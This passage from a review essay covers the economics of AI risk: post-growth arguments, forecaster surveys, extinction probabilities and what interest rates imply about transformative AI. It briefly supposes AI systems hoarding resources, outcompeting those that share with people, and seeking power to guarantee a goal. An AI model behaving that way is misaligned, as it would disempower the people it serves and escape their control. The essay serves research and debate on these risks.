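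Mohseni is also less hopeful than Thompson about competition between AI systems. Systems that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster than those that share with people, so competition could eliminate the ones that share. Developers could prevent this by shutting down the selfish systems, or customers by abandoning them, but either group would have to notice the problem and still be able to act on it. Competition is therefore most useful while people still have real choices, and it can't be relied on to restore those choices once they are lost.

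### Whether a growing economy makes AI more dangerous

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal and aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy devoted to endless growth makes AI more dangerous. Companies race for profit at the expense of safety, and efficiency savings lead people to consume more. An AI that learned to pursue growth might also treat people as resources for its own expansion.

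They recommend caps on the energy or computing power that AI uses, not-for-profit ownership of leading AI companies, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They favour specialised tools over agents that act on their own. They also want AI to practise *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising any one measure.

Their strongest point is about racing for profit, and models of competition between AI companies support it. But competition can be fierce without growth. Two countries with stable economies could still race to build AI weapons. The claim that AI would adopt the economy's goal is much weaker, because developers don't train today's systems to maximise GDP, and a publicly owned laboratory could also build a system with the wrong goals. Satisficing doesn't remove the danger either, because a system told to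 make sure everyone had enough might seek a great deal of power to be certain of succeeding.

Growth also funds safety, as in the models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Technological progress can bring new defences too. A cap on AI's computing power could therefore help if it slowed the development of dangerous systems more than it slowed safety research.

Gradual disempowerment weakens this defence of growth. People can pay for safety only if they have money or can vote to spend public money on it. If AI made the economy ten times as large and nearly all the new income went to a few owners, total wealth would be a poor measure of how much protection everyone else could obtain. The owners would still want to avoid their own extinction, but they might spend much less on preventing other people from losing power.

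### Early signs

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become, since people can't control laws they don't understand. Looking at how people now hold power suggests other useful measurements.

| What to measure | What would be worrying |
|---|---|
| Government revenue | A few AI companies supply most of it |
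| Army, police and civil service | Machines replace the people who could refuse an order |
| Strikes | Employers keep operating with AI and stop making concessions |
| Appeals against AI decisions | Courts, officials or customers can no longer get them reversed |
| Control of companies | Chains of ownership give a few people control over more of the economy |
| Laws and public spending | They follow most voters' wishes less closely than before |

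Each of these could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Strikes may fail in a recession, and wealthy Americans already had more influence over policy than other voters before AI could do much work. It would be much stronger evidence if several changed together in countries and industries that use AI heavily. Evidence that people could still reverse the changes, for example by taking work back from an AI system after a public vote, would count against the argument.

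A falling labour share would not prove the argument, even if AI caused it. Wages can rise while the share falls, and income is only one source of power. Suppose a country's labour share drops from 60% to 20%, but a public fund owns half of all capital and pays everyone an equal dividend. Its people still receive 60% of income as wages and dividends, and they may control the fund through their votes. In another country the labour share stays at 60% while the government automates its army and police and stops holding elections. Someone tracking only the labour share would worry about the first country, although people in the second have lost far more power.

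## What economists, AI researchers, forecasters and the public say

Nobody can yet check models of growth, wages and lost power against experience, so researchers have also asked people what they expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

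### Economic forecasts to 2050

Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress is slow, AI will be able to do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. If it is moderate, AI will be able to do nearly all of those that take five days. If it is rapid, AI will surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots will be able to help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person.

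On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 13% and the public at 18%. The table shows the median forecasts for the United States in 2050. The economists' overall forecast allows for all three possibilities, and the last four columns assume rapid progress.

| Measure | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid | Superforecasters, rapid | Public, rapid |
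|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (% a year) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Labour force participation rate (%) | 62.6 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth (%) | 71.2 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Some of the fall in participation has little to do with AI. Even with slow progress, the economists expect a rate of 59.2%, largely because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, they expect it to be 4.2 points lower, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

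The forecasts also suggest that capital owners would gain more than workers from rapid progress. With rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, and the labour share would be 45% instead of 50%. If those shares applied to the whole economy, total pay would be about 13% higher and capital owners' income about 38% higher. The median household would have about $100,000 a year after inflation instead of $93,000, a gain of 7%.

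These are modest effects for machines that surpass people at most tasks. In Korinek's baseline AGI scenario, growth eventually reaches 18% a year. The surveyed economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, below the illustrative 3% to 5% threshold for transformative AI. Their reasons included the slow spread of earlier technologies and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. They also thought ageing and trade wars could offset some of the gains.

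Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical figures shown in the survey. The sample is another weakness, since only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey and only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this made little difference.

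### Why the forecasts differ

Two economists might disagree because one expects AI to improve faster, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The researcher Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the pace of AI was the main source of disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the *variance* of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. They separated each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters, then divided each into a part about which scenario will happen and a part about what would follow within a scenario.

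For GDP growth in 2030, the economists' forecasts divide as follows:

| Share of the total variance | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between forecasters accounts for 16.4% of the total variance, and nearly all of it concerns AI's effects. Forecasters also disagree about participation in 2050 mainly because they disagree about AI's effects, which accounts for 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about the scenario accounts for 0.2%. But most of the variance in both cases comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%.

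The method understates disagreement about pace because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts the resulting gap in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't overturn the finding. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Growth in 2030 is 0.6 points lower with slow progress than with moderate progress, so moving from 17% to 60% changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the middle half of the economists' forecasts for moderate progress alone spans 0.8 points.

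The finding is less secure for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists could agree on a scenario and still expect very different AI in 2050. Karger and colleagues also note that people could imagine different abilities under the same scenario, such as excellent software with clumsy robots. Still, a separate panel in February 2026 made much the same economic forecasts, even though it considered rapid progress more likely than these participants did.

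If the finding is right, evidence on how quickly firms reorganise around AI and whether displaced workers find other jobs would be more useful than better tests of AI models, which won't settle the economic argument.

### Support for retraining, basic income and job guarantees

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the US government should adopt particular policies. The table gives the percentage of each group in favour.

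| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Universal basic income | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Job guarantee | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

Economists and the public differ most over the job guarantee, which would offer a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wants one. Economists expected it to raise participation more than any other policy, by two percentage points in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, but 56.8% of them opposed it, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The two groups made fairly similar forecasts for the economy, so their disagreement probably reflects different views about what governments should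 do, or can do well.

Economists expected the basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. That is a serious drawback while the economy needs workers, but a much smaller one if machines can do most jobs. The proposal also included a 15% tax on goods and services, so someone who liked the payment but not the tax might have rejected it.

The survey measured support for these policies in general, not support if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Several economists wrote that fast automation could overwhelm programmes that move people into new jobs. Economists' 72% support for retraining therefore reflects the future they expect, in which most people still have work to retrain for.

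### How likely people think catastrophe is

No poll appears to have asked economists as a group for a probability of human extinction. Karger and colleagues did not ask for one, although a few economists mentioned existential risk as a possible drag on GDP. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, which regularly polls more than 80 economists, lists no question about an AI catastrophe among its recent polls. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh suggests that economists neglect the subject because their tools work best for small changes and risks that have a price, and poorly for unlikely events of enormous scale.

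The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The 5% is for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean answer to that question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large probabilities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

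The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It paid participants with different views for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

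A follow-up brought together 22 people from the two sides. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Much of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how the world works.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked about the chance of AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Combining these estimates with the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk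 of about 3%, assuming moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress. LEAP includes economists, but the published results do not show their answers separately.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
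| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The public is less worried than experts about some dangers but also less hopeful about AI overall. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Only 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

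Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put economic and catastrophic harms on the same scale. They asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they do now. Their average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for AI concentrating power and wealth. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

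These figures look far more alarming than the extinction estimates mainly because the study used a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. It counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about 0.3% of one year's US GDP. An expert who expected AI to cause a mild recession could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a deadly pandemic. The researchers warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

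Some people who build AI give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that.

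### What the probabilities are worth

People often call such an estimate *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that by "doom" some mean literal extinction and others something broader. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times the median for extinction.

Small changes in wording can also produce logically inconsistent results. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or severe loss of power because people failed to control AI, but 5% for AI causing the same outcome in any way, which must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%.

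The 14% for rapid progress in Karger and colleagues' survey needs a similar caveat, because participants forecast which scenario a panel of experts would later judge the best match. That is slightly different from forecasting the technology itself. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on LEAP after readers pointed out an error involving a question of this kind.

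Who answers may matter even more than the wording. At a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Surveys of researchers may have a milder form of this problem. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people Grace and colleagues invited took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. If others stayed away for the same reason, the median is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, points out that nearly everyone who took part answered some version of the extinction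 questions, so few people dropped out on reaching those questions.

Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, which might make them underestimate the risk. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so a link between knowledge and worry doesn't prove that the knowledge causes the worry. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 AI models, but these answers aren't an independent opinion because the models learned from human writing.

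Forecasters have a short record of predicting the pace of AI. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of the year, the best models would complete 3.4-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect models to reach eight hours until 2030. If this measure has doubled as quickly as METR's main one, about every 3.6 months, models passed eight hours around October 2026. This suggests that forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious, but it doesn't show whether forecasts of extinction are too low, because those also depend on how people and governments respond.

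Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, argue that such probabilities should not guide public policy at all. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained number isn't one. Insurers can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of similar accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid because they understand the physics and have seen many small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is no better than anyone else's on this subject.

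They think a forecaster's success with elections or wars doesn't help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By one common scoring rule, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

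The number is that large because the two forecasters answer different questions, almost none of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. The second forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, but only about five would. Researchers can therefore measure a forecaster's skill with rare events. The stronger objection is that skill in predicting events such as earthquakes and coups may not carry over to predicting extinction by AI.

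Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Believing that AI will change the world is a common reason to study it, and under some scoring rules a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. These are reasons to distrust high estimates, but they don't support any particular lower estimate.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some estimate in mind, and that calling a risk negligible is also a forecast, though a vaguer one. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, adds that forecasts are useful because they change as evidence arrives. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters could watch troops gather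 on the border, and it is less clear what the equivalent signs of an AI catastrophe would be.

Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal mistakes that words would hide, including one in Hickman's own example. Hickman describes a person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a major AI cyberattack at 1%, but who would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Multiplying the last two figures gives an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate.

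The disagreement over probabilities matters for some decisions but not others. Suppose a US government programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of its current level. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the programme is worth its cost as long as the risk is above 0.003%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 40 times that threshold, so the programme is worth funding on either their estimate or the worried group's, provided it works as assumed. A long ban on advanced AI would cost far more, and whether it is worthwhile could depend on which group is right.

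Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the programme's effect is as much a guess as the risk. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which would include a cheap and effective safety programme. Their case against using the probabilities is strongest for costly restrictions that make sense only if a particular estimate is right.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

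Some critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years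 and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All groups in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

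In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The studies are good evidence against a strong, immediate distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

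People can also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and regulate. That is the more important version of the objection, because voters can care about both bias and extinction even if a government agency drops one to work on the other.

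*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one way this might happen. Talk of extinction could make AI seem powerful and attract investment, and the resulting excitement could crowd out attention to present harms. But ChatGPT's release may have caused both the investment and the fear, so their growing together is weak evidence that the fear attracted the investment. A better test would be whether work on fraud or discrimination shrank when work on catastrophic risk grew, measured by research budgets, regulators' staff and parliamentary time.

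## What interest rates and share prices imply

Economists have looked for beliefs about AI in market prices because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when their forecasts are wrong. They pay most attention to the *real interest rate*, which is what lenders earn after inflation. It should rise whether investors expect AI to bring great wealth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

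To derive the link, take someone deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. They would rather have the dollar now because they are impatient and because humanity might not exist next year. If they expect to be richer by then, an extra dollar will also matter less to them, by an amount that depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. The interest has to make up for all of this:

real rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + γ × expected growth.

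With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% adds one percentage point to either rate.

The rate on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates over its life. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in 20 years' time, the 30-year rate would be

(20 × 3% + 10 × 11%) / 30 = 5.7%,

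while the 10-year rate would stay at 3%. Uncertainty weakens the signal. If there is a 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% immediately and an 80% chance that it stays at 2%, the 30-year rate is only about 3.7%. A bond is worth most to people in the future where they stay relatively poor, so that future counts for more in its price.

Interest rates are a much better guide to expectations of explosive growth than to fears of extinction. A 5% chance of extinction, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly rate if it is spread over 30 years. Real rates often move by more than that for other reasons, so they can't show whether the researchers' estimate is too high.

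### The historical evidence

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and real interest rates. They used inflation-linked government bonds. Because payments on these bonds rise with prices, their *yield* (the yearly return from holding a bond until it matures) is close to a real interest rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to come before faster GDP growth.

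They also compared real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that relationship held far outside the range of the data, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to real rates, not the eight that the formula gives when γ is 1. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real-rate changes.

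The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on whether fear of human extinction raises interest rates across an economy.

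### What low rates implied about AI

In an earlier essay, published in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how high the 30-year real interest rate would be if investors expected transformative AI. They assumed an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

| Investors' assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
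|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, even lower than the 2.8% their model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds.

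The model is of little use for judging whether AI will be safe. Raising the chance that transformative AI, if it arrives, leads to extinction from 0% to 100% lifts the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because an extra dollar would be worth almost as little after years of 30% growth as it would be after extinction.

Later interest rates have stayed well below the high values in the table. Long-term US government bonds yielded around 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024 (Björkegren, 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*), a real rate of roughly 2% if investors expected inflation of a little over 2%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. With 2026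 nearly over and no sign of 30% growth, investors look right to have rejected the shortest timeline.

Low rates are weaker evidence against more capable AI, because investors may expect such AI to have modest effects. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who forecast growth of only 3.5% in 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. With γ = 1, investors who agreed with these economists would want a rate only about one percentage point higher than if they expected growth of 2.5%.

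### How bonds react to new AI models

Economists can check whether interest rates move when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and from 15 days before to 15 days after. To see whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years.

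Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was statistically significant in the shorter window but not the longer one. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that yields moved no further than usual around releases in 2023 and 2024, but fell unusually often.

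Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus users brought forward or pushed back their median date for general AI. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but not around the other 13. The result remains statistically significant after dropping any one release, but not after dropping certain sets of two or three. GPT-4, one of the releases in the sample, came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which also moved bond markets.

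The formula predicts that yields would rise if investors took faster AI progress as news of higher growth or greater danger, but yields fell. In a simple version of the model with γ = 2, this implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or an end to scarcity, because both have the same effect on bond prices. Over all 30 releases, the implied fall in expected growth is about 1.5 points, most of the usual 2%. Andrews and Farboodi find changes this large surprising and the model's assumptions implausible, so they consider other explanations.

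A drop in investors' fear of extinction or hope of abundance cannot alone explain the changes in bond prices. Either outcome would make money worthless, so a change in its probability should move the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity by the same percentage. But among longer bonds, the ordinary ones gained more than the inflation-linked ones.

Another explanation is that AI's gains go to people who don't buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Under the formula, if the workers who buy bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, they will lend at 1% − 1% = 0%, however fast the economy grows. People have a reason to save more if they fear losing their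 livelihood, but less if they fear extinction.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated this argument, replying that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so if the winners from AI wanted to spend their future wealth now, their borrowing would push rates up. For that to happen, the winners must know in advance that they will gain and be able to borrow against wealth they don't yet have. Otherwise, low rates are compatible with enormous growth and very unequal gains.

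AI could also lower yields by making government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. However, if this were the main reason for lower yields, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change. AI may also enrich people who save much of what they gain, and their savings would push rates down.

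The results also depend on which models are included. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample consists of closed models, which only the developer can run or alter. Björkegren added *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, leaving almost no overall effect. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, or the pattern may be due to chance in a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open models, so the disagreement may result from which releases each study includes.

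### Whether people can insure against AI

People who might lose income to AI could try to protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores how far this would work. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

In the model's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to a typical household, whose consumption therefore falls by 25%. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times. The household will pay extra for AI shares because they pay more when it is poorer. If the yearly chance of such an advance is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times. High AI share prices could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as optimism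 about it.

The protection is only partial, because much AI capital is in private hands or will belong to companies that don't exist yet. People with no savings can't buy even the public shares. Chen argues that government transfers could fill the gap. In an extreme case, AI multiplies total output by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the advance, even if 27% of the revenue was wasted.

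In another of Chen's results, households that can't insure themselves prefer to block AI even though a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. According to the preface, this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The numerical example also assumes a very high γ of 10.

No asset can insure anyone against extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the payout. A higher chance of extinction therefore makes AI shares less useful as insurance. If a fifth of these AI advances killed everyone, AI shares in the model would cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5.

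The closest thing to a bet on extinction is to borrow money and spend it before extinction happens. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay $5 on average. Spending the money lets them enjoy their remaining time, but it protects nobody unless they spend it on lowering the risk. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think markets underestimate AI could borrow to fund safety research.

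### Why share prices are hard to interpret

Faster growth can lower share prices because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future dividends. If dividends grow with the economy forever, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. With impatience of 1% and γ = 2, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%, a gap of 3% and a price of 33 times the dividend. Growth of 10% gives an interest rate of 21%, a gap of 11% and a price of 9 times the dividend. With γ = 1, the price is the same at both growth rates.

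AI companies' profits could grow much faster than the economy, so their shares might still rise. But governments might tax or nationalise a company that built transformative AI, and that company might not be listed on the stock market, as Chow and colleagues note. A high share price could also reflect a bubble instead of a sound forecast of profits, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. Even if the forecast is accurate, the profits could come from replacing workers or charging monopoly prices. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the US stock market or in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares around model releases.

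*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest US technology firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending suggests that the firms have high expectations for AI, although competition between them could also explain it.

### Why investors might miss transformative AI

Investors may pay little attention to events decades away, and betting on them is hard. A rise of three points in real rates would cut the value of a fund of 20-year bonds by about 60%, so an investor who had bet against the fund would make a large profit. But if rates fell first, the investor might run out of money before they rose. The investor would also gain nothing if AI killed everyone before other investors changed their minds.

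In defence of markets, Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that lithium producers' shares had soared and worked out that hydrogen bombs used lithium. But some people already knew that secret, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so there may be no such knowledge for prices to reflect.

Even investors who foresee fast growth may not demand higher rates. An extra dollar could stay valuable no matter how rich people become, either because there are new products to buy or because people want to have more than others. In both cases the formula's growth term shrinks or disappears, although extinction risk would still raise rates.

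A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret. The US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. Heavy government borrowing can raise real rates, and so can corporate borrowing to build data centres, even if the centres later prove a poor investment. A rise would be better evidence that investors expect transformative AI if it appeared in inflation-linked bonds in many countries, including those with little public debt and few data centres.

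## How governments, central banks and companies have weighed the risks

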